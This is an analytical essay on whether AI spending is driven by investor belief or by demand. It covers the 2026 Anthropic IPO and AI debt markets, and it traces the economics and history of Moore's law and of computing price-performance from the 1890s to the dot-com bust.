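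According to *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026), Anthropic's filing for a public offering briefly made investors more optimistic in the last week of October. Then Alphabet reported slower growth in search advertising and its shares fell 13 percent in a day, while Amazon reported a sharp drop in free cash flow.

A larger fall came on November 5. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that voters had overwhelmingly rejected data centers two days earlier. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) also cites higher interest rates and doubts about the return on AI spending. The heaviest losses were at companies that depend on continued construction or on borrowing. During the day Nvidia fell 9 percent, AMD 15 percent, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and relies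 heavily on debt, 12 percent, while Amazon fell only 2.5 percent. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's bonds against default reached a record.

Within days, some banks had become reluctant to finance new deals, even with guarantees from companies such as Google. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that the extra interest on ten-year hyperscaler debt had risen by about half a percentage point since January, compared with 0.2 points for strong industrial companies outside AI. A company like Microsoft can afford that increase, but smaller borrowers faced a harder market. The cloud company Nebius had already dropped a planned bond sale in October and taken a secured bank loan instead.

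Anthropic's initial public offering on November 19 was the largest on record, raising $81 billion at $83 a share, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, about $2 trillion at midday and $1.75 trillion at the close. Investors' estimates of its worth moved by half a trillion dollars in a few hours, with no comparable change in its business.

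Anthropic's offering succeeded, but it shows that investors can keep buying shares in a leading developer while lenders become more cautious about the companies that build its data centers. Anthropic needs both groups because it rents most of its compute.

### Decisions that are not about returns

Some decisions about compute have little to do with expected profit. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic still has to pay rent on its chips during the delay. If training compute grows fivefold a year, six weeks of growth is a factor of about 1.2, so one delay barely affects the long-run trend.

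The delay still differed from what some readers of Anthropic's filing had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded that Anthropic would leave most slowing of AI development to industry-wide agreements. Anthropic has some room to act alone because it is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

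Investors react to such decisions, so the decisions can become part of the feedback between investor beliefs and AI spending. In September the Nasdaq fell 147 points, less than 1 percent, on the Monday after AI executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Voters and local officials can have a larger effect. Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put around 30 percent of the data-center capacity expected in the United States in 2028 at risk. Even an accurate forecast of AI revenue would not predict those pauses.

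Rivalry can push spending the other way. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that using AI to improve AI is the core of its plans, and warns that it will lose to competitors if it fails at this. A company that believes this may keep buying compute even when the expected return looks poor, because it thinks falling behind would be worse.

### The case that demand leads

The best argument that AI spending doesn't depend mainly on feedback from investor beliefs is that customers are paying. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. About 80 percent came from businesses that pay by usage. Growth then slowed to 45 percent over the third quarter, which would still multiply revenue 4.4 times in a year if it continued. Mowshowitz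 adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion, so it had used little of its investors' money.

Anthropic's valuation has risen no faster than its revenue since September 2025. The table combines valuations from AllMind, Fortune (2026) and Marketplace with annualized revenue from the same period. The last revenue figure is four times the third-quarter figure.

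| Date of valuation | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | up to 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| By June 2026 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | up to 21 |
| November 2026 | $1,750 billion | $67 billion | 26 |

The valuation grew almost tenfold while revenue grew about 13-fold, so the ratio of valuation to revenue in the last column fell. If enthusiasm alone were driving the valuation, that ratio should have risen. A company worth 26 times its revenue still needs years of growth to justify its price, so investors' beliefs matter to the level of the valuation even if they explain little of the increase.

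Hutcheson, who studied Anthropic's loans, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors supplied nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centers under a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. They arranged much of it before revenue surged in 2026. The timing also weakens the claim that the lenders' forecast was self-fulfilling. Annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May, but the chips had only begun to arrive by August, so they can't have produced that growth. By Biggs's test, the lenders were responding to a change that was already under way.

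But Hutcheson wrote three months before banks became wary of guaranteed deals. Others in the industry already saw money as the scarcer resource, and The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck.

Supply has been short throughout the boom. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The price of renting chips rose during the year, whereas a glut would have lowered it. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew 63 percent in a year and its backlog of signed orders nearly doubled to more than $460 billion.

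Executives also argue that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that it was dramatically riskier, partly because the company could find other uses for spare capacity. This reasoning is sound for one company with a profitable core business, but less reassuring for the industry, because companies that all build for fear of their rivals can together build more than customers will pay for.

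The order backlog is weaker evidence than the revenue. Anthropic alone has pledged at least $390 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, so some of the future demand these suppliers count depends on money that a developer hasn't yet earned. Kahn puts Anthropic's total commitments at up to $750 billion, much of which it must pay even if its customers use little. Those customers can often leave with little or no notice, and in June they had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, or roughly $1 for every $70 of commitments at Kahn's upper figure.

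### Telling demand from belief

Revenue per dollar of capex should hold up if demand is driving the spending and fall if spending is growing faster than demand. It has fallen at the hyperscalers. According to Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026), revenue at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5 percent in 2025, while capex grew 60 percent. Their plans for 2026 implied revenue growth of 15.5 percent and capex growth of 80 percent. Together these rates would cut revenue per dollar of capex by more than half in two years. The measure is crude, because it includes advertising and retail sales and because a data center earns nothing while it is under construction. Comparing AI revenue with capex from one or two years earlier would be more informative, but most of these companies don't report AI revenue in enough detail.

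At Anthropic the ratio has moved the other way. The company says it makes more than $2 of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. With compute for research included, its published totals give about $1.35 in the first half of 2026 and $1.70 in the third quarter. The improvement favors the demand-led account, though it covers only nine months at one company.

The more AI spending is funded by debt, the more it depends on lenders' confidence. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $250 billion of debt in 2026 and $420 billion in 2027, Reuters reports. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives capex of $777 billion and about $1.1 trillion for those years, so debt would equal 32 percent of spending in 2026 and 38 percent in 2027. These are rough upper estimates, since some new debt replaces old debt and the two forecasts may cover different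 companies. A rising share would mean that a loss of confidence among lenders could stop more of the construction. It would not prove that demand is weak, because a company with firm orders may sensibly borrow to meet them.

The sell-off offers a test of whether investor belief or demand drives spending. If belief does, companies that rely on outside money should cut their orders soon after losing access to it, even while their existing chips remain fully rented. Microsoft, which can still fund its capex from its own cash flow, should cut much less. If demand drives spending, orders should fall only where rents and usage have fallen first. Local limits on construction could delay both kinds of company, so the clearest evidence would come from orders for sites that already have permits and power.

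## Moore's law as engineering regularity or industry commitment

Whether computation keeps getting cheaper after AI spending levels off depends on what has made it cheaper so far. If Moore's law follows from the physics of small transistors, changes in investor sentiment should have little effect on it. But if it held because chip companies all expected it to, it resembles the feedback between beliefs and AI spending.

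### What Moore predicted

In 1965, chips were new and expensive, with a few dozen components such as transistors (tiny electrical switches) and resistors. Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Most of the cost was in the package, so adding components spread that cost over more of them. But larger circuits were more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some number of components, the cost of discarded chips exceeded the savings. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make.

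The original law describes the growth of this cost-minimizing number. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, which implied a doubling every year. Extending the line to 1975 gave 65,000 components. That many components of the existing size would fit on a quarter of a square inch, so the forecast did not require smaller ones. Moore thought making such circuits with few defects would take engineering effort but no fundamental research.

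Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reviewed the forecast in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He noted that annual doubling since 1959 implied chips about 65,000 times as complex, and that line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometers to 5. The economist Kenneth Flamm, in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), reports that Moore attributed a factor of 32 to smaller features, 20 to larger chips and about 100 to cleverer layouts. Layouts made the largest contribution, 42 percent of the growth on a log scale. Moore thought they could add only another factor of four, so he predicted that by about 1980 the number of components per chip would double every two years.

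Moore's revision proved roughly right, although his reason for it was wrong. The lithography specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) that Moore was thinking of a new type of memory chip whose tight grid left no wasted space to eliminate. Intel dropped the design because it made too many errors, but microprocessor transistor counts still doubled about every two years. Ordinary memory chips improved faster, quadrupling in capacity every three years. The press adopted the equivalent rate, a doubling every 18 months, as Moore's law.

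### The arithmetic of cheaper transistors

A count of components says nothing about cost. A chip with four times as many transistors is no bargain if it costs eight times as much to make. Flamm (2019), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, supplies the missing link with an identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

Chipmakers print many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, and "good silicon" is the part that yields working chips. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, called a node, traditionally cut the length of the smallest printable feature by 30 percent. Area depends on length squared, so a transistor then needed about half as much silicon as before (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

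If processing a given area of silicon always costs the same, each new node halves the cost of a transistor. The yearly improvement then depends only on how often a new node arrives. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years afterwards. The table adds a five-year interval for comparison.

| Years between nodes | Yearly fall in cost per transistor | Yearly growth in transistors per dollar | Growth over ten years |
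|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 1.41-fold | 32-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 1.26-fold | 10-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 1.15-fold | 4-fold |

Mack attributes the constant processing cost to three improvements. The share of chips that worked rose from about 20 percent in the 1970s to between 80 and 90 percent, wafers became larger, and machines became more productive. Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, cost 100 times as much in 2015 as 35 years earlier, but they worked 100 times as fast. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a given area, including defective chips, rose 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998. Without better yields to offset that rise, the 21 percent yearly fall in transistor cost would have been 16 percent.

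Prices fell faster than the basic arithmetic implies. From 1974 to 1995, the quality-adjusted prices of both memory chips and microprocessors fell about 30 percent a year. Flamm attributes the gap for memory to ingenious design. For example, engineers stacked parts of the memory cell vertically, so each generation needed about 30 percent less silicon than it would have with shrinking alone. That lowers the cost after three years from half the original to 35 percent of it, a fall of about 30 percent a year.

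### Why smaller transistors also worked better

Cheaper transistors would have been less useful if they had also been slower or hotter. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking transistors could make them faster and reduce their power use at the same time. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* reproduces their scaling rules, which take only a few steps to derive.

Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k*, and divide the voltage by *k* too. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same. The current falls by a factor of *k*. The capacitance, or charge stored per volt, is proportional to the transistor's area divided by the thickness of its insulating layer, so it also falls by *k*. Four results follow:

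- The switching delay is proportional to voltage × capacitance ÷ current, so it falls by *k*.
- The power each transistor uses is voltage × current, so it falls by *k*².
- The number of transistors in a given area rises by *k*².
- The power used in a given area therefore stays the same.

With *k* at 1.4, one node puts twice as many transistors in the same area and makes each 1.4 times as fast, without extra heat. The chip can then perform about 2.8 times as many switching operations per second. This gave engineers a strong physical reason to shrink transistors, because they did not have to trade one benefit for another.

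The rules worked only while the voltage could keep falling. As transistors shrank below about 100 nanometers in the early 2000s, current leaked through them even when they were off. Lowering the voltage further would have increased the leakage, because a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage also switches off less completely. Engineers therefore largely stopped lowering the voltage.

A transistor's switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock rate (cycles per second). At a fixed voltage and clock rate, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 cuts its capacitance, and therefore its power, by the same factor, but twice as many transistors fit in the same area. That area then gives off 1.4 times as much heat. If engineers also raise the clock rate 1.4-fold, the heat doubles.

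Clock rates stopped rising around 2004. Flamm finds that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on standard tests of integer arithmetic grew 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, about 33 percent from 2000 to 2004, and 17 percent from 2005 to 2016. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only when software can divide its work among them.

Transistors nevertheless kept getting smaller and cheaper on a two-year schedule for another decade. Neither Dennard's rules nor the cost identity can explain that schedule, because neither contains a time variable. Dennard's rules give the same benefit for a 30 percent shrink whether engineers take two years to achieve it or ten. The physical case explains why each step was worth taking, but something else must explain why the steps came so regularly.

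### A schedule that companies kept together

Moore's law looks regular partly because new versions replaced ones that had stopped fitting. It first described the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, then the number on the most complex chips, then the capacity of memory chips and sometimes the speed of processors. These changes made the law look more accurate than any single forecast had been. Moore's 1975 graph also shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible.

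Transistor costs fell for decades, and changes in how people stated Moore's law can't explain that. Flamm suggests that the law worked through expectations. A chip company might have earned more by introducing new technology less often if its rivals had done the same. But each company expected the others to keep to the schedule, so it had to keep to it too. In the early 1980s, most American manufacturers were late with 64-kilobit memory chips, while Japanese companies delivered theirs on time and took much of the market.

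Suppliers needed a shared schedule too. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody points out that making chips takes many interdependent steps, with tools and materials from different companies. A better lithography machine is of little use if the chemicals it needs arrive three years later. Mody describes two opposing views of the law. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. The historian David Brock thinks the industry's leading institutions in effect legislated it, because a common target helped them coordinate.

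Mody sides more with Brock and borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's description of economics as "an engine, not a camera." Economic theories help shape the markets they describe, and Moore's law shaped the industry's plans in a similar way. MacKenzie called such paths of technical development self-fulfilling prophecies. Merton originally defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as starting from a false belief, but engineers had good reasons to think smaller transistors were possible.

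In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) argues that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips and outcompete rivals. Intel couldn't keep to the law's schedule unless other companies developed the equipment it needed, so Moore and close associates promoted the law throughout the industry. The strategy may have developed gradually, since Moore recalled that nobody seemed to be planning a business around the 1975 forecast.

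By the 1990s the industry was writing down its schedule. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes a 1992 workshop, chaired by Moore, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government set out a roadmap of technical requirements for the next 15 years, which they updated in 1994. Many experts doubted that the historical pace could continue, but they could not agree on how to model a slowdown, so the organizers assumed that memory chip capacity would keep quadrupling every three years.

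Later editions of the roadmap marked in red any requirement that no known manufacturing method could meet, and engineers called a row of such entries the "red brick wall." Kyu finds that identifying these problems 12 to 15 years ahead gave researchers time to solve some of them. But the roadmaps didn't assign or fund research, so companies and governments still had to decide whether the targets were worth the money.

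### The speed-up of the 1990s

The mid-1990s provide a rough version of Biggs's test for self-fulfilling prophecies, because the interval between process nodes shortened from three years to two while the laws of physics stayed the same.

The change followed a deliberate effort. American chipmakers founded a research consortium, SEMATECH, in 1987 to catch up with Japan, and the Defense Department paid half of its $200 million yearly budget. In 1991, a government-sponsored workshop proposed reaching 0.12-micrometer features by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. According to Spencer and Seidel, people in the industry generally thought the technology could advance faster but questioned whether this was worth the cost. SEMATECH's 1992 long-range plan then prioritized shorter intervals between technologies.

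The published roadmaps lagged behind what happened. The table compares the 1994 schedule with the years of introduction that Flamm reports.

| Smallest feature (micrometers) | Year in the 1994 roadmap | Year introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | 2001 |

The industry got three years ahead of its own schedule over three generations. The 1999 roadmap called for a return to a longer interval, but companies ignored this and introduced the next node after two years. The roadmap was therefore hardly a binding commitment. The process of planning it may have helped suppliers work together, but its dates did not determine the pace of new nodes.

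Competition is the main alternative explanation. Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were expanding quickly, which gave American companies reason to speed up with or without a consortium. Intel was also catching up with the memory makers. Flamm estimates that it was three years behind them in 1991 and one year behind in 1995, and that it drew level in 1997. Intel's two-year pace was therefore, at first, partly a result of adopting methods that others had already proved. Catching up can't explain why the pace continued until 2014, or why the whole industry adopted it.

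Flamm thinks it may be impossible to separate the effects of coordination from those of announcing a faster target. The episode is still strong evidence against Kelly's view that people can do little to change the pace. In Flamm's identity, shortening the cycle from three years to two raises the yearly fall in transistor cost from 21 to 29 percent.

Price declines in the late 1990s overstated the acceleration. Memory chip and microprocessor prices fell more than 60 percent a year, but Flamm calculated that, even with continued design ingenuity, the sustainable rate of decline was 41 percent. Flamm attributed the difference to temporary causes, such as tougher competition and fluctuating demand.

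### When the target outlived the pace

Commitment was not enough to keep the two-year schedule, which ended at Intel with the node introduced in 2014. Flamm reports that Intel expected its next generation no earlier than late 2019, about five years later. Intel remained committed to Moore's law after the schedule ended. In its *Press Kit* on the law, the executive Ann Kelleher is still confident that the company will maintain it "for the next decade or longer."

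Costs had started to become a problem earlier. Chipmakers had repeatedly offset the rising cost of processing silicon by moving to larger wafers, because many manufacturing steps process a whole wafer at once. The last such move, to 300-millimeter wafers, came around 2002. In 2005, Intel planned to introduce 450-millimeter wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, at the 22-nanometer node. It introduced that node in 2012 on 300-millimeter wafers, and the industry never adopted the larger size.

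Flamm takes Intel's figures from a chart that the company showed to investors. Between 2002 and 2014, the cost of processing an area of silicon rose 2.5-fold, while the area per transistor fell by 96 percent. The cost per transistor therefore fell 89 percent, or 17 percent a year, well short of the 29 percent that halving at constant processing cost would have given. The chart may overstate Intel's progress, because it shows exactly the same rate of shrinkage for five generations in a row. Flamm suspects that Intel calculated the rate from a trend instead of measuring it.

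Companies that paid others to make their chips had more reason to complain about costs. Samsung's marketing director for contract manufacturing said the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometers. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometer generation and stayed with 28-nanometer graphics chips for five years, until 2016. If a new node makes transistors smaller but no cheaper, the table based on Flamm's identity no longer applies, however often nodes arrive.

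Memory targets slipped as well. Kyu traces the planned area of a memory cell through successive roadmaps. The 2001 edition set a target of 0.0041 square micrometers for 2013, and the 2013 edition gave a close figure of 0.0047 for that year. The 2001 edition also set a target of 0.0019 for 2016, but the 2017 edition postponed it to 2019. The nearest red brick wall was 12 years away in the 2001 edition and only four years away in the 2017 edition.

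The failure is a less decisive test for two reasons. First, some of the delay was Intel's own. Its Taiwanese rival TSMC was reportedly making a newer generation in volume by early 2017, though Flamm notes that many in the industry considered this only half a step ahead of Intel's. Second, the commitment may have weakened before the pace slowed, because Intel and other companies reportedly withdrew from the international roadmap around 2012. However, they may have left because the targets were becoming unrealistic, in which case the withdrawal was a symptom of the coming slowdown.

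Price statistics point to a broad slowdown but overstate how abrupt it was. The official American price index for microprocessors fell nearly 50 percent a year around 2000, 11 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2011 and 3 percent a year from then until early 2015. Transistor costs on Intel's chart were still falling quickly in years when the index hardly moved. The index also reflects changes in Intel's margins and depends on how statisticians adjust for quality. One study found no slowdown in quality-adjusted Intel prices, but Flamm concludes that it probably left out relevant chip characteristics.

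### A learning curve instead of a calendar

Walden Rhines, who formerly ran the chip design software company Mentor Graphics, explains Moore's law as a learning curve, a pattern in which each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by about the same percentage. This explanation doesn't depend on an industry commitment or on any particular kind of transistor. Van Gerven (2023) reports in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Rhines plotted the cost of an electrical switch against the total number of switches ever made. On logarithmic axes, the points form a straight line from vacuum tubes through single transistors to modern chips. Rhines concludes that computing will keep getting cheaper after Moore's law ends, because companies will find another way to make switches.

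A learning curve and a fixed yearly decline in cost look identical while output grows steadily, but they differ when it doesn't. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit costs by 30 percent, and cumulative output doubles every year. Costs then fall 30 percent a year, and the latest year's production is half of all the units ever made. If annual production then stays flat, the next doubling takes two years, the one after it four, and the third eight. The yearly fall in cost drops to 16 percent, then 9, then 4. Flat spending would also slow the decline, but by less, since the same money buys more units as they get cheaper.

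Rhines's version is therefore less reassuring about an AI slump than it first appears. Costs would keep falling, but how fast they fell each year would depend on how much people bought. Rhines's version can also account for the 1990s if the boom in personal computers made cumulative output double more often.

Causation can run in either direction, which weakens the argument. People buy more switches when switches get cheaper, so a straight line would appear even if all the cost reductions came from research and none from experience. Rhines considers it a strength that the curve holds however engineers reduce the cost, but this also means the curve can't show which activities a company could cut without slowing progress.

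### The growing price of each step

Sustaining Moore's law took more money and more people every decade. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the usual doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about as often as before only because the industry kept expanding its research effort.

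Factories became more expensive too. Kyu reports that the cost of a chip plant doubled every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, and reached $14 billion in 2015. At that rate, a plant would have cost about $14 million in 1975. Flamm cites estimates that the cost of an advanced chip design also rose, from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014. As fewer companies could afford both, many gave up manufacturing and sent their designs to specialists such as TSMC.

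Growing sales paid for all this. According to Flamm, American semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09 percent of US GDP in 1965 to 0.77 percent in 1997, growing about 7 percent a year faster than the national economy. The steady fall in transistor costs thus depended on a spending trend that, like AI spending today, could not continue indefinitely. Spending grew much more slowly than AI spending does now, which helps explain why the trend lasted for decades. Mody likewise notes that if the market for microprocessors disappeared, companies would lack the capital and the incentive to continue Moore's law.

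So the distinction between investor-driven spending and engineering-driven costs is overstated. Physics determined how much chips gained from smaller transistors and ended the automatic gains in speed. Shared expectations and competition had more influence on how often new generations arrived, but they could not maintain that pace once processing costs rose too fast. Nothing in this record suggests that progress stops when investment growth slows, and the more likely risk is a longer wait between generations.

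If chip spending grows 5 percent a year and each node still halves the cost of a transistor, the number of transistors bought grows 1.48-fold a year with two years between nodes, 1.32-fold with three and 1.21-fold with five. AI chips also improve through better design, so their price-performance may not follow these figures exactly. But a forecast that hardware will keep improving 1.4-fold a year after spending levels off assumes that chipmakers will keep paying for progress at the pace they reached during a long expansion.

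## The price of computing through depression, war and the dot-com bust

Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, argues that hard economic times have never slowed the fall in the price of computing. They should slow it if progress in chips depends on companies continuing to pay for it. His *Transcending Moore's Law* (steve.blog, 2009), written during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, calls the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy," meaning that economic conditions don't affect it. In this account, the Great Depression, the world wars and later recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend. Jurvetson accepts that computer companies' revenue and profits swing widely, so his claim is close to the hypothesis that AI spending can collapse while price-performance keeps improving.

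The evidence is a chart by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that plots how much computation a constant dollar buys. Jurvetson found it in a 1999 book and has extended it several times. The version in steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) shows a 10<sup>21</sup>-fold improvement. Kurzweil's own comment on recessions, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, is about economic growth rather than the price of computing. It describes recessions as a weak cycle, after which the economy returns to its earlier path.

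### What the chart leaves out

Each dot on the chart is the machine with the best price-performance of its day, from a tabulator used in the 1890 US census to recent AI chips. Thousands of other machines would fall below the line, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. One dot in the 2024 version is a prediction for 2026 and represents a chip from Mythic. Jurvetson has invested in this type of chip, according to steve.blog.

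A chart of record holders can't show a decline, even in years when most buyers pay more for computing. A year in which nobody built a better machine doesn't show up either, because readers connect the points on either side. If a recession kept most companies from replacing their old computers, the chart would look the same as long as one manufacturer kept improving its machines.

The vertical scale is logarithmic, and each step is a factor of 100. On a chart 20 centimeters tall, a factor of ten is slightly less than one centimeter. Suppose computation per dollar was doubling every three years, Kurzweil's estimate for the early twentieth century, and then stopped improving for all of the 1930s. By the end of the decade, computation per dollar would be a tenth of what the trend implied, but the dots would be only about a centimeter below the trend. A stall from 1929 to 1933 would lower them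 by less than four millimeters.

The data are hard to check too. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, could not find Kurzweil's sources or establish whether his figures were adjusted for inflation. The inflation-adjusted series they compiled for computation per dollar also grew exponentially. The rapid growth of recent decades is not in doubt, but the Depression falls in the part of the chart with the weakest data.

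### Comparing a clerk with a computer

The economist William Nordhaus built a better-documented record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices, starting with calculation by hand. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

No single test suits every machine, so Nordhaus links several. He rates early calculators mainly on addition, treating multiplication as repeated addition if the machine could only add. For computers from about the Second World War to 1975, his measure also includes memory and the time needed to read and write data. He rates later computers on how they run standard sets of programs. To check whether errors had built up along the chain, Nordhaus had a modern PC do a long series of simple additions and multiplications. By this test,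 the PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person, while the chained index had given 410 billion, a small gap over such a long span.

Nordhaus's cost of computation includes operating costs and a yearly charge for the machine, based on 10 percent real interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use. He then adjusts for inflation.

On this measure, computing improved little before the war. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine did in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. Nordhaus finds a gain of perhaps tenfold from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Cost fell by an estimated 0.6 percent a year before 1945, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

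After 1945 the picture changes completely. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates into the yearly growth of computation per dollar.

| Period | Yearly growth in computation per dollar |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01-fold |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84-fold |

An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), put growth since 1940 at close to 50 percent a year. That agrees with a separate estimate, reported by AI Impacts, of a tenfold gain every 5.6 years, or 51 percent a year.

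Researchers agree much less about the years before the war. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose data inspired Nordhaus's study, found a far larger gain. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), he says that machines became a thousand times as fast as manual methods between 1900 and 1940. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time would give a gain of about 10,000-fold in computation per dollar over the same 40 years. Nordhaus found some errors and little documentation in Moravec's data, so he went back to original sources. Even so, he considers only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Errors of that size can't explain a hundredfold disagreement, so Nordhaus's finding of slow early growth is more credible than Kurzweil's steady growth.

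### Did military money cause the break?

A break in 1944 fits Nordhaus's series best, although neighboring years fit almost as well. The largest change in the whole record came during the Second World War, even though Jurvetson lists the world wars among the events that had no visible effect.

Governments paid for machines that few businesses would have bought. According to Nordhaus, a typical calculator around 1940 cost about $6,000 in 1996 dollars, while a typical computer around 1950 cost $2 million. Britain built Colossus to break German codes, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. The Army remained so involved in computing that its technical manuals are Nordhaus's main source on computers built from 1945 to 1961.

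But the new technology began to appear before the large budgets did. The Atanasoff-Berry Computer, which a physicist and a student built at a college in Iowa, used vacuum tubes and cost about $7,000. It is dated 1942 in the 2002 study's list and is the first machine there to compute more cheaply than a tabulator from 1907. ENIAC cost $487,000 and lowered the cost of computation by a further factor of five. Two years later, IBM's 604, a commercial product, lowered it by another factor of four.

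Military funding and electronic computers arrived within a few years of each other in the 1940s, so their effects are hard to separate. The funding probably brought the electronic computer forward by some years, since it paid for expensive prototypes before there was a commercial market. It is less likely to explain why costs kept falling for the next 60 years, when businesses and households came to buy most computers. Still, if public money changed even the date of the break in the trend, the trend depended partly on who was paying.

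### Two machines for the Great Depression

Nordhaus lists only two machines from 1929 to 1933, the Burroughs Class 16 of 1929 and the IBM Type 601 of 1933. Computation on the Burroughs machine cost 31 times as much as on the IBM. Taken literally, this means computation per dollar grew 2.4-fold a year during the Depression, faster than in any decade since.

The Burroughs machine was a poor value for raw calculation. It cost 85 times as much per computation as the 1907 tabulator, while the IBM machine cost almost three times as much as the tabulator. Differences this large were common. Two machines dated 1919 differ 25-fold in cost per computation, so such differences would hide a few years of faster or slower progress.

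The best price-performance on the list did not improve from 1907 to 1942. The trend had hardly begun by the time of the Depression, so the Depression's apparent lack of effect is not evidence that computing can withstand a financial collapse.

Deflation creates another problem. The dollar gained so much value between 1929 and 1933 that, under Nordhaus's inflation adjustment, a calculator with an unchanged price became about 35 percent more expensive in constant dollars. Computation per constant dollar would therefore have fallen even if calculators and their prices had stayed the same.

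### The dot-com bust, one PC at a time

The dot-com bust could have interrupted the trend, which was well established by 2000. Technology shares collapsed that year and demand for computers fell. The 2002 study lists one new Dell computer for each year around this time.

| Year | Computing power (index) | Price | Growth in computation per dollar from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 623 | $3,900 | – |
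| 1999 | 1,180 | $1,900 | 2.96-fold |
| 2000 | 1,840 | $2,500 | 1.34-fold |
| 2001 | 2,500 | $2,850 | 1.27-fold |
| 2002 | 2,760 | $1,110 | 1.75-fold |

Computation per dollar grew 2.0-fold a year from 1998 to 2000 and 1.5-fold a year from 2000 to 2002. The choice of computers could explain this apparent slowdown during the bust. In 2002, computing power rose only 10 percent, so almost all of that year's large gain came from replacing a workstation with a cheap desktop. The large gain in 1999 also came partly from a switch to a cheaper model. With one machine a year, these figures can establish at most that computing kept getting cheaper.

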